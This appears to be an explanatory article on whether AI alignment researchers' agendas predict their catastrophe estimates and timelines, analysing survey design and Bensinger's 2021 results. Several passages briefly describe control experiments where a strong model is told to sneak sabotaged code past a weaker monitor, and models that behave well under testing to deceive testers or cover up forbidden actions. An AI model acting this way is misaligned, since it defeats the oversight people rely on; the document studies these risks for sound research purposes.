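# Survey evidence on research agendas and AI risk estimates

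## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Alignment researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophic failure is and what kind of research would help to prevent one. Many people in the field suspect that the two disagreements are related, with researchers who run experiments on current AI models tending to be hopeful about the outcome and those who favour theory tending to be pessimistic. This is a claim about what researchers believe, so surveys are a natural way to test it.

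Much of the difficulty of alignment lies in supervising AI systems. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains this with chess. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's, and people overseeing a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, describes a further difficulty in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). A model can behave well in every situation people can check but for the wrong reasons, and then its good behaviour may not carry over to situations they cannot check.

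### Four research agendas

A research agenda is the line of alignment work that a person mainly pursues. The consultancy Arb Research described dozens of these lines in the 2025 edition of its annual review of technical AI safety. That is too many categories for a survey, but four broad agendas cover much of the field. Many researchers work on more than one.

Empirical work tests and improves alignment methods through experiments on existing AI models. One example is research on "model organisms", which Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares to the use of fruit flies in biology. Researchers create conditions in which a real model becomes misaligned, to see how easily this happens and which remedies help. They might train a language model on one narrow antisocial task and then check whether it also lies or resists shutdown in unrelated situations. Arb Research reports that this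 can happen.

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In a typical project, researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies deception, then use it to flag possible deception while the model is running.

Control researchers assume a model may be working against its overseers and look for ways to get useful work from it safely. In a typical experiment, a strong model writes software while a weaker, more trusted model scores each piece of code for signs of sabotage and passes the most suspicious pieces to a person. Other researchers instruct the strong model to get harmful code past these checks and count how often it succeeds.

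Theoretical work is conceptual or mathematical research on agency, goals and alignment that does not depend on experiments with current models. A theorist might try to prove under what conditions an AI system that can rewrite itself would keep its original goals.

The popular contrast between hands-on researchers and theorists fits these agendas rather badly, since the first three all involve experiments on real models. Those three also differ in how pessimistic their starting assumptions are. Arb Research gives most lines of work a "target case", roughly how bad a situation the work has to cope with. The target is the average case for the routine tuning of models that AI companies do. It is the worst case for control, for reverse-engineering a model's circuits, and for the most abstract theory. If people's expectations followed these labels, control researchers would resemble theorists more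 than the engineers who tune models. But the labels classify projects, and a person can prepare for the worst case without thinking it likely.

### Risk estimates and timelines

A risk estimate, informally called p(doom), is the probability a person gives to an AI-caused catastrophe. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts it at effectively zero.

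Estimates vary partly because they refer to different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe, a wider term that also includes other lasting losses of humanity's potential. In a 2021 survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. One respondent objected that this might include a future far better than the present that fell short of something better still. The respondent would have given a lower number for outright disaster alone.

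Who answers matters at least as much. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the question before the event began, and that the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. The audience had chosen to come, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. A gap of that size between theorists in one survey and experimenters in another would therefore prove very little. Comparing the two groups requires asking both the same question at about the same time.

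A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as the year by which they see a 50% chance of it. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no settled meaning, so the date is of little use unless the person also defines AGI. Someone who expects software able to do any office job by 2030 and machines able to do any manual job by 2038 could honestly give either year as their AGI timeline.

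Timelines also combine technical and political expectations. In their notes to a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within the next few years. A person who expected such a deal would report a long timeline without thinking the technology was far off.

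### Three forms of the claim

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a common version of the idea: much of a person's risk estimate comes down to prior beliefs and to whether the person gives more weight to theory or to empiricism. The post expresses optimism that iterative development will solve alignment. Its claim about risk estimates concerns which kind of evidence people trust. That is easily confused with claims about what they do for a living and about cause and effect, so it helps to keep the three apart.

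The *group claim* is that people who work on different agendas differ in their average risk estimate or timeline. To test it, a survey has to record each respondent's main agenda and their probability or date for an event defined the same way for everyone. It also needs enough respondents on each agenda to compare them. A single average for the whole field can't test the claim, however large the sample.

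The *preference claim* is that people who prefer different research agendas differ in outlook. An agenda preference is a judgement that a line of work is promising or deserves more resources, whether or not the person works on it. In *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers in industry, academia and civil society rated 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Testing the preference claim requires both ratings like these and risk estimates from the same people, to check whether the two vary together.

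Researchers can favour a kind of research they don't do themselves. *Concrete reasons for hope about AI* reports that Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's best-known pessimists, favours interpretability research, though he apparently expects less from it than the optimists do. A theorist with his views would count as a theorist under the group claim but as a supporter of interpretability under the preference claim.

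The *causal claim* is that the agenda changes the belief, or that the belief determines the choice of agenda. Either seems possible. Someone who works with well-behaved models every day may grow more hopeful. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* describes such trust in current models, though it attributes most of it to the models being too weak to seize power. Someone who already thinks experiments will miss the worst problems may also go into theory for that reason. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to survey the same people before they settled on an agenda and again some years later, and even then a third factor might explain both the belief and the choice.

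### Why tractability is not risk

Alignment is tractable if researchers can solve the technical problem with a realistic amount of effort. A survey respondent can think alignment is tractable and still give a high risk estimate, because a catastrophe also depends on whether anyone builds dangerous AI and whether the builders use the solution.

A crude model makes the point. Suppose that catastrophe follows whenever someone builds sufficiently powerful AI without a working alignment method in place. Let *b* be the chance that someone builds such AI in the period the question covers, *s* the chance that researchers have solved the technical problem by then, and *u* the chance that the builders apply the solution if there is one. Then

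risk = *b* × (1 − *s* × *u*).

Ana, an invented researcher, thinks the technical problem is very solvable (*s* = 0.9), but she expects careless companies to deploy AI without the solution more often than not (*u* = 0.4). She is nearly sure that somebody will build such AI (*b* = 0.95), so her risk estimate is 0.95 × (1 − 0.36), or about 61%. Ben, also invented, thinks the problem is very hard (*s* = 0.2), but he trusts builders to use a solution if they have one (*u* = 0.9). Above all, he expects governments to halt development, which leaves only a small chance that anyone builds such AI (*b* = 0.15). His estimate is 0.15 × (1 − 0.18), or about 12%. Ana is more optimistic than Ben about tractability, yet her p(doom) is about five times his.

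Real researchers reason in similar ways. One of Bensinger's respondents gave 26% to a drastic loss of value from too little technical safety research, and 66% to such a loss from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The respondent explained this partly by saying that the builders might apply a solution poorly or not at all. Soares thinks there is a very large chance of AGI killing everyone, but in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) he calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He regards alignment as a more or less normal scientific problem, and is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on the parts that matter most.

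A single person's estimates can show the same thing. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most favourable of his plans and at 75% where there is almost no dedicated effort to prevent one, although the technical problem is the same in both cases. The halt Ben hopes for also appears in Anthropic's description of a pessimistic scenario, where alignment is essentially unsolvable and the right response is not to build very advanced AI at all. Anyone confident that the world would respond in that way could be completely pessimistic about the technical problem and still have a low p(doom).

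### Reasons to expect a link, and reasons to expect none

The best argument for a link starts from the normal engineering process, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this loop works for AI, humanity probably survives, since people can probably fix the problems they can see. The danger is in cases where the loop fails, for example because capabilities jump so suddenly that the first attempt has to succeed, or because a model behaves well in testing to deceive its testers. Experiments are useful to the extent that failures appear early enough to fix, so expecting such early failures is a reason both to run experiments and to be hopeful.

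Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, makes the same connection in *AI alignment metastrategy* (2023) but argues against the step-by-step approach. She would stop as much capability research as possible and develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents before testing anything ambitious, partly because she believes nobody can yet measure whether an AI system is aligned. A system might follow human wishes only while humans had power over it, and it would pass every test during that time. She also expects AI progress to be uneven, so methods developed for one design may be useless for the next.

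This is a good argument, but it is weaker than it looks. Wentworth advises researchers to concentrate on the cases where iteration fails, because people probably survive in the others anyway. That advice applies just as well to someone who thinks failure is unlikely. A researcher who is 90% confident in trial and error could work on theory for the sake of the remaining 10% and still be optimistic.

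Researchers who are pessimistic about AI risk can also favor more experiments. Hubinger considers current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones, above all those that companies train to pursue goals in the world over long periods. He wants to build model organisms of problems that have not yet arisen in practice, so that researchers can study them while failures still do little harm. He also values interpretability because it may still provide feedback after models learn to behave well under observation. One researcher's views cannot establish anything about averages, but his case shows that someone can doubt ordinary trial and error and still have a thoroughly experimental agenda.

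The strongest reason to expect no link between research agendas and risk estimates is that people also choose their work by what they are good at, who will hire them and who will supervise them. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on tuning model behaviour, mostly at AI companies and with funding from most of the industry. Many of them presumably took the job because it was a good job that suited their skills. *Expert Survey* warns that newcomers in particular may drift towards the most visible laboratories and the prevailing style of research. If most careers start this way, someone's agenda reveals little about their risk estimate, even if the few who chose on principle all fit the stereotype.

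There is little direct evidence on which of these forces is stronger. No published survey appears to report catastrophe probabilities or timelines for each of the four agendas. Bensinger came fairly close by asking respondents for their employer and whether they did technical or strategy research, but a control researcher and a pure theorist would both have ticked "technical". Most of the other evidence is even less direct, consisting of either probabilities from people whose agenda nobody recorded or opinions about agendas without probabilities.

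## How to record a researcher's agenda, risk estimate and timeline

A survey that tests the group claim may hide a real difference between agendas, or create a false one, if respondents are sorted badly by agenda or a question about catastrophe is loosely worded.

### Four ways to assign an agenda

The obvious way to record researchers' agendas is to ask them, because they know how they spend their time, including on unpublished work. But they may interpret the labels differently. Someone who trains probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect when the model is lying could reasonably call the work interpretability, control or ordinary empirical research. A one-sentence definition next to each option reduces this problem. It also helps to ask how respondents divided their time over the past year, because a forced choice records someone with a 55–45 split as working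 on only one agenda.

A researcher's employer is easier to check, and at small specialised organisations it is a good guide to their agenda. Most researchers at Redwood Research, the nonprofit laboratory that developed AI control, presumably work on control or something close to it. But Arb Research also lists control work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which all employ people on other agendas too. At a large company, the employer's name may not even show that someone works on safety. Arb Research's table of five AI companies puts the safety team at less than 5% of staff at each. Managers don't necessarily set the agenda either. The review quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything.

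Publications show what a researcher has finished, and they are available even for people who never answer surveys. But a researcher who changed direction last year may have published nothing on the new topic, and some kinds of work are published less often than others. Arb Research searched thousands of papers and posts for its 2025 review and admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that one can write a paper about. A theorist who has spent two years on half-formed ideas in private documents would barely appear in such a review.

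A finished paper can also belong to several research areas. *Expert Survey* lists the same 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues as example work for three: changing specific behaviours of a model, defending against hidden backdoors, and studying model organisms of misalignment. Lists of people are even less precise. The online version of Arb Research's review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), defines "pragmatic interpretability" as work on concrete safety problems instead of complete reverse-engineering. Lee Sharkey is listed under both pragmatic interpretability and reverse-engineering. The pragmatic entry also includes David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Anyone building a dataset from such lists would have to decide how to handle people whose main job is clearly something else.

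The remaining method is to have people rate how promising each line of research is, then assign each person to the one they rate highest. This suits the preference claim but not the group claim, since someone may rate a line of research highly because they think too few people work on it, even though they don't work on it themselves.

A researcher's self-description, employer, publications and ratings can each point to a different agenda. Suppose a researcher named Clara builds monitors to catch sabotage by models that may be working against their users, so she describes her agenda as control. She works for a large AI company where most of the alignment staff tune and test models, so her employer would suggest empirical work. Her publications would suggest theory, because three of her last four papers are mathematical, though they date from before she joined the company. She rates interpretability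 highest, because she considers her monitors a stopgap until somebody can read a model's goals directly.

In a small survey, how one researcher is classified can noticeably change a group's average. If Clara's risk estimate is 50% and the survey includes five interpretability researchers who average 20%, adding her to their group raises its average to 25%. Leaving her with the control researchers keeps it at 20%. Self-description with printed definitions is the best of the four methods for the group claim, because that claim is about what people mainly work on. Employers and publications are more useful for checking who failed to respond.

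### What ratings of promise can show

*Expert Survey* is a good test of how much ratings can show. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran it with seven colleagues between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers in the areas the survey covered, and 53 rated at least one area. The response rate was therefore 10.3%, slightly below the 10.6% the team reports.

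Respondents first chose one or more of 20 broad categories that matched their expertise. Each category contained a handful of narrower areas, 105 across all categories, and respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien's team multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

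Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons scored 20.22, and tests for deception and scheming scored 20.19. Monitoring of AI agents and tests of hacking ability were also in the top five. Control of untrusted models came 15th, with a score of 17. These ranks are based on very few ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area and four rated control, so one different rating could have moved either of them several places.

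Theoretical approaches clustered at the bottom, as the team reports, but the bottom three places went to research on why neural networks learn as they do, for example the geometry of the functions that training minimises. This is general machine learning theory, and few alignment theorists would recognise it as their agenda. The closest match to theoretical work on alignment is a category of six areas on theoretical foundations and provable safety, which ranked between 45th and 72nd. Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th with a score just under 11. The theoretical foundations of evaluation, a more practical kind of theory, came 24th.

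Respondents saw only the areas in categories they had chosen, so everyone who rated embedded agency had claimed some expertise in theoretical foundations. The ranking is therefore not evidence that experimenters look down on theory. It shows that people who claimed theoretical expertise had modest expectations of theory, while people who claimed expertise in evaluations had high expectations of evaluations. Some respondents may have belonged to both groups.

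The two-year deadline in the tractability statement probably lowered theory's scores as well, because two years is a short time to finish a mathematical research programme. The deadline cannot explain the whole result, because embedded agency also averaged only 3.55 out of 5 on importance, against 4.67 for monitoring agents, and the importance statement set no deadline.

The survey's main limitation for studying who is optimistic is that O'Brien's team asked for neither a risk estimate nor a timeline. They asked about respondents' expertise, but the options were as broad as "machine learning/AI" and "computer science/engineering". These two accounted for 84% of the answers, and a control researcher, an interpretability researcher and a mathematically minded theorist could all have picked either. The team recommends that future surveys ask for specific areas of expertise and use them in the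 analysis to check whether people favour their own field. Comparing agendas on risk would require the same answers.

### Lists of agendas do not match

All of these methods need a list of agendas to sort people into, and the published lists divide the field differently. The annual review that Arb Research now produces had four main headings in its 2023 edition: understand existing models, control the thing, make AI solve it, and theory. "Control the thing" covered ways to affect a model's behaviour predictably, including editing its internals, teaching it human values and keeping its goals stable in new situations.

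Control in today's sense was a single entry under the 2023 heading. The compilers guessed that about ten people worked on it full-time, compared with roughly 1,000 who tuned model outputs. Anyone who confused the heading with today's control agenda would therefore count almost everyone who worked on tuning as a control researcher. Because tuning and control start from very different assumptions, this mistake could badly distort a comparison of risk estimates.

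By 2025 the review had about 70 agendas and a new main division, between black-box work, which studies a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box work, which looks at its internals. Evaluations, which shared a heading with interpretability in 2023, now have their own section. The table shows roughly where the four agendas fall in each scheme.

| Agenda | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | *Expert Survey* |
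|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical work | Split between "understand existing models" and "control the thing" | Mostly black-box work and evaluations | Several categories, including fine-tuning and the science of evaluation |
| Interpretability | "Understand existing models" | White-box work | Interpretability, explainability and transparency |
| Control | One entry under "control the thing" | One agenda within black-box work | One area within robustness |
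| Theoretical work | "Theory" | Theory | Mainly theoretical foundations and provable safety |

Even theory, the most stable row, has unclear boundaries. The 2023 edition filed shard theory, an account of how values might form inside a learning system, under theory, although its main output that year was experimental. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, does not divide the field into theoretical and empirical work, on the grounds that many topics include both.

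Arb Research partly addresses this problem by describing each agenda's approach separately from its topic. An engineering approach improves outputs by trial and error. A behavioural approach studies how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, and a cognitive approach studies the algorithms inside the model. Maths and philosophy, the fourth approach, supplies concepts for the others. A survey could ask about topic and approach in separate questions, which would distinguish an interpretability researcher who wants a quick, useful tool from one who wants a complete explanation of a network.

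The review's "target case" labels cannot replace asking researchers what they believe, because the labels record only the compilers' best guess about how much optimism each agenda implies.

### Labels change their meaning

People can also keep the same label while their work changes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had spent the past year moving to problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, using experiments on simpler stand-in tasks to measure progress. They acknowledge that much of the work they now propose is not mechanistic interpretability, the field's name for reverse-engineering a model's computations. Neel Nanda began his talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,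 with an example from Anthropic, where interpretability researchers had studied whether a Claude model realised it was being tested.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. It had pursued a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss a problem. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including cases where they tried to cover up forbidden actions. A researcher who builds monitors of a model's internal activity to catch such problems could reasonably answer "control" on a survey, though they still have an interpretability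 job title.

The ratings in *Expert Survey* show that "interpretability" covers a wide range of work. Validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, while analysing the features and circuits inside a network ranked 60th, one place below embedded agency. Raters also disagreed far more about circuits. A survey with a single box for interpretability would group together people from both ends of this range.

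Such drift can create a false trend. Suppose five of ten interpretability researchers are reverse-engineers who each put the risk of catastrophe at 40%, and the other five build practical tools and put it at 20%, so the group averages 30%. Ten empirical researchers all say 10%. A year later, the tool builders start describing their work as empirical. The interpretability average rises to 40% and the empirical average to about 13%. Both groups appear to have become more pessimistic, although nobody has changed their estimate.

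Because researchers may define an agenda label differently, the best approach is to ask about their activities as well as the label. Respondents could say whether they inspect a model's internals, whether they design for a model that is actively working against them, and whether their results depend on experiments with current models. Later researchers could then regroup the answers under their own definitions.

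### Asking for a risk estimate

Questions about beliefs need as much care as the classification of agendas. A question about catastrophe must specify the event, its cause, the time frame and any assumptions. Otherwise, respondents will fill in the missing details themselves, and those with different agendas may do so differently.

A risk estimate depends heavily on how severe an outcome it covers. The "severe harm" in *Expert Survey* could come from one large industrial accident or cyberattack, so a respondent might be almost sure that AI will eventually cause such harm and still put human extinction at 1%. The estimate also depends on which causes are counted. Some people take an AI catastrophe to mean a takeover by misaligned systems, while others include a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI's help. If two researchers with these different definitions both give 10% to a takeover and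 a further 10% to catastrophic misuse, one would report 10% and the other 20%.

A deadline brings timelines into the answer. Leaving aside catastrophes that happen without AGI,

P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(AGI by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050, given AGI by 2050).

Suppose an experimenter and a theorist both think that if AGI arrives by 2050, there is a 20% risk of catastrophe by then. The experimenter is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2050, and the theorist is only 50% sure. Their estimates of the total risk are therefore 18% and 10%. The experimenter looks almost twice as pessimistic, although they agree about how dangerous AGI would be. Asking for both the probability of AGI by 2050 and the risk if it arrives, instead of only the total, would reveal this agreement.

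Assumptions about what people do in the meantime may matter most, as the wide spread in Greenblatt's own estimates suggests. If theorists assumed that today's level of effort continues and experimenters assumed a large increase, that difference alone could create a wider gap between their estimates than any real disagreement about the technology. A survey can legitimately ask for an overall estimate that accounts for everything people are likely to do, or for an estimate that assumes a specified level of effort, but the two questions measure different beliefs.

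### Asking for a timeline

A timeline question needs a milestone that respondents can recognise. *Expert Survey* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away. The company table in Arb Research's review lists leaders' timelines for fully automating AI research and development, one of which is mid-2027. Software might automate that work without being able to run a hospital ward or repair a roof, so the two kinds of date refer to different milestones.

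If a survey defines AGI loosely, experimenters and theorists could give different answers because they understand the term differently. Experimenters might take it to mean a model that can do most computer-based jobs, while theorists might reserve it for a system that can pursue its own goals in any environment. A survey can avoid most of this problem by describing the milestone without using the word AGI.

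Late invitations can also distort comparisons between agendas. Two months after the first round, O'Brien's team invited 45 more specialists in categories that too few people had rated. That was sensible for ratings of promise. In a timeline survey, though, researchers on some agendas would have answered later than the rest, perhaps after a major model release, and the effect of the release could be mistaken for a difference between agendas.

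The table below gives one way to make each choice. AI Impacts has asked thousands of AI researchers differently worded questions, which gives some idea of how much such choices matter. However, the same wording could still affect the answers of researchers on some agendas more than others.

| Choice | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The least severe outcome that counts | "Human extinction, or humanity permanently losing control of its future" |
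| Cause | Whether misuse and war count | "Because AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend" |
| Deadline | A calendar date | "Before 1 January 2050" |
| Condition | What respondents should assume about arrival and safety effort | One question taking everything into account, and one that assumes the milestone is reached by 2050 |
| AI milestone | A task or ability, with no reliance on the term AGI | "AI can do all the research work of a leading AI company without human help" |
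| Feasible or in use | Whether the ability has to exist or people have to rely on it | "At least one developer has such a system, whether or not it is on sale" |
| Form of the date | Probabilities for fixed years, or years for fixed probabilities | The years by which the respondent sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, with "never" allowed |
| Answer format | Enough precision at the low end | Any percentage, including decimals, instead of bands such as 0–20% |

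### How one word could divide the agendas

Survey answers are hard to compare if respondents apply different standards to an ordinary word, even when the question specifies precise dates and outcomes. One of the two questions in Bensinger's 2021 survey concerned losses caused by not doing enough technical safety research. Whether research was "enough" depends partly on what it is supposed to deliver, and researchers with different agendas may well disagree about that.

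Suppose an experimenter and a theorist agree on the following probabilities:

- 10% for a catastrophe because researchers never find a working alignment method;
- 12% for a catastrophe because the method works in careful hands, but the builders apply it carelessly;
- 8% for a catastrophe because the builders ignore a good method altogether.

Both therefore put the total risk at 30%. The experimenter thinks research was sufficient if it produced a method that works when used properly, so the experimenter blames careless builders for the 12% and answers 10%. The theorist thinks a method so easy to misapply is an unfinished solution, so the theorist adds the 12% and answers 22%. In the survey results, the theorist would appear more than twice as worried, which would seem to give some support to the popular story that experimenters are hopeful and theorists are gloomy.

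We don't know whether real theorists read the phrase more strictly, and the bias could run the other way. An experimenter might count the careless builders as a research failure because more testing would have exposed the mistake. Survey designers can find out by first asking every respondent for the total risk, then asking which of these cases they would attribute to insufficient research. If researchers with different agendas agree on the total and differ only on the attribution, they think catastrophe is equally likely but disagree about what counts as enough research.

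## Surveys that asked safety researchers for a probability

Between 2020 and 2024, three surveys asked people who work on AI safety how likely an AI catastrophe was. None reported results by research agenda, so anyone testing the group claim with their data has to use a substitute, such as a respondent's employer. The results are also dated, since participants in the first two surveys answered before ChatGPT existed and before control was a recognised line of research.

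Newer surveys do not seem to have filled the gap. *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, a poll by CaML, reported no risk estimates or timelines. CaML, which works on making AI systems compassionate, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and a panel of 14 researchers how far they agreed with statements about alignment. Of the forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will evade interpretability tools, while the panel was close to evenly split. One reader pointed out that close to half of the panel worked mainly on animal welfare, digital minds or extreme suffering in the far future, which is unusual among alignment researchers.

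### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Bensinger sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He received 44 responses (about 38%) and published them without names alongside *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. He wrote directly to the research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford. The 117 is approximate, partly because OpenAI's representative posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and had to guess how many members worked on long-term AI risk.

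In question 1, Bensinger asked for the chance that too little technical safety research would cause a drastic loss of future value. In question 2, Bensinger asked for the chance that AI systems would cause such a loss by not doing what the people deploying them wanted. To show what enough research might look like, Bensinger suggested a comparison with a world where ten thousand top researchers worked on safety for the equivalent of 200 years, well before anyone built AGI. Respondents could enter any probability. The mean answers were about 30% to question 1 and 40% to question 2, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Answers to each question ranged from about 2% to 98%.

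Respondents could name an employer, tick boxes for technical work and for strategy or governance work, and leave comments. Only one person described a technical project of their own, which was designing "practical lifelong learners", meaning AI systems that keep learning after their initial training. This person sounds like an experimenter and answered 50% to both questions, well above the medians. The other 43 gave even less information about their daily work.

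### Technical and strategy researchers

Bensinger published one comparison between kinds of researcher, as part of checking a prediction he made in 2017. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in question 1. Of the survey respondents who named one of these employers and ticked at least one box, 11 of 19 (58%) gave more than 10%. Among those who had ticked the technical box, 10 of 15 did. The individual answers show that the other four were all strategy researchers at FHI, one of whom gave more than 10%.

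| | Above 10% on question 1 | 10% or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Strategy researchers only | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 19 |

With only 19 people, the difference between 67% and 25% could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the kind of work people did had no bearing on their answers. In that case, the four strategy researchers would be like four people drawn at random from the 19, 11 of whom answered above 10%.

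There are 3,876 ways to draw four names from 19. A draw with exactly one high answer must include one of the 11 high names and three of the 8 low ones. There are 11 ways to pick the high name and 56 ways to pick the three low ones, so 616 of the 3,876 draws produce the split Bensinger found. The same method gives the probability of every other split.

| High answers among the four | Number of draws | Probability |
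|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 1.8% |
| 1 (the actual result) | 616 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 39.7% |
| 3 | 1,320 | 34.1% |
| 4 | 330 | 8.5% |

The two-sided version of the test adds up the probabilities of all results, in either direction, that are no more likely than the actual one. Here those results are zero, one and four high answers, and their probabilities add up to a p-value of about 0.26. If technical and strategy researchers did not differ, a split at least this unusual would turn up about one time in four. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

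The test assumes that the two groups think alike, so its p-value of 0.26 is not the probability that they do. With only four strategy researchers, the test also had little chance of detecting a real difference. The p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if none of the four had given a high answer.

The comparison also depends on Bensinger's choice of threshold. Two of the four strategy researchers and three of the 15 technical researchers answered exactly 10%. If the threshold were "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", the counts would be 13 of 15 technical researchers and 3 of 4 strategy researchers, and most of the difference would disappear. Bensinger's forecast would also have been correct, since 16 of 19 is 84%.

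The individual answers allow a broader comparison that includes people who worked at Open Philanthropy or named no employer. The 26 respondents who ticked only the technical box had a median of 22.5% on question 1 and 35% on question 2. The 10 who ticked only the strategy box had medians of 12% and 16.5%. Technical researchers in this sample were somewhat more worried than strategy researchers, but the technical box covered all four research agendas, so the comparison doesn't directly show whether experimenters are more hopeful than theorists.

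### Employer as a stand-in for agenda

Comparing respondents by employer is slightly more informative. In 2021 MIRI was known for theoretical work, while OpenAI trained some of the most capable language models of the time. If experimenters are more hopeful than theorists, OpenAI's staff should have given lower probabilities than MIRI's, and they did. The figures below come from the individual answers.

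| Employer named | Respondents | Question 1: median (range) | Question 2: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% (26–98%) | 70% (66–98%) |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% (10–68%) | 39% (15–63%) |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% (5–25%) | 42.5% (6–50%) |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% (2–25%) | 26% (2–30%) |
| FHI | 10 | 10% (8–50%) | 15% (10–56%) |
| None, leaving out one person who gave only ranges | 16 | 20% (3–92%) | 35% (3–95%) |

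MIRI's lowest answer to question 1 was 26%, and OpenAI's highest was 25%, so the two groups do not overlap. Luck is a poor explanation, because randomly dividing the 11 answers into groups of five and six would separate them completely only about 0.4% of the time (2 of 462 possible divisions). Bensinger had described his methods in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* before releasing the results, and at least one reader correctly predicted that MIRI's estimates would be much higher than other people's.

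So there was a real difference between the MIRI and OpenAI staff who answered, but it is much less clear whether it had anything to do with theory. MIRI had been warning about catastrophe for years, and people who found the warnings convincing had a reason to apply for a job there, whatever kind of research they liked. Its researchers also talked to each other every day. Either of these could have produced high estimates at MIRI even if its staff had only done experiments.

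It is also unknown which OpenAI respondents were experimenters. Five of the six ticked the technical box, the other ticked neither box, and they recorded nothing else about their work. Respondents with the same employer can also differ widely. Both CHAI respondents ticked the technical box, but one answered 10% to question 1 and the other 68%. They may have had different agendas, or the same agenda and different opinions, and the data don't show which.

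Seventeen respondents left the employer field blank. Twelve of them ticked only the technical box, and those 12 gave answers to question 1 ranging from 3% to 92%. If even one of the high answers in this group came from someone at OpenAI, the OpenAI and MIRI answers would overlap. The group may well include people who had recently left OpenAI and could no longer list it as their employer. No respondent named DeepMind, so it is missing from the table, although it employed many people who worked on current models. Bensinger also warns that people's views may have affected whether they answered at all.

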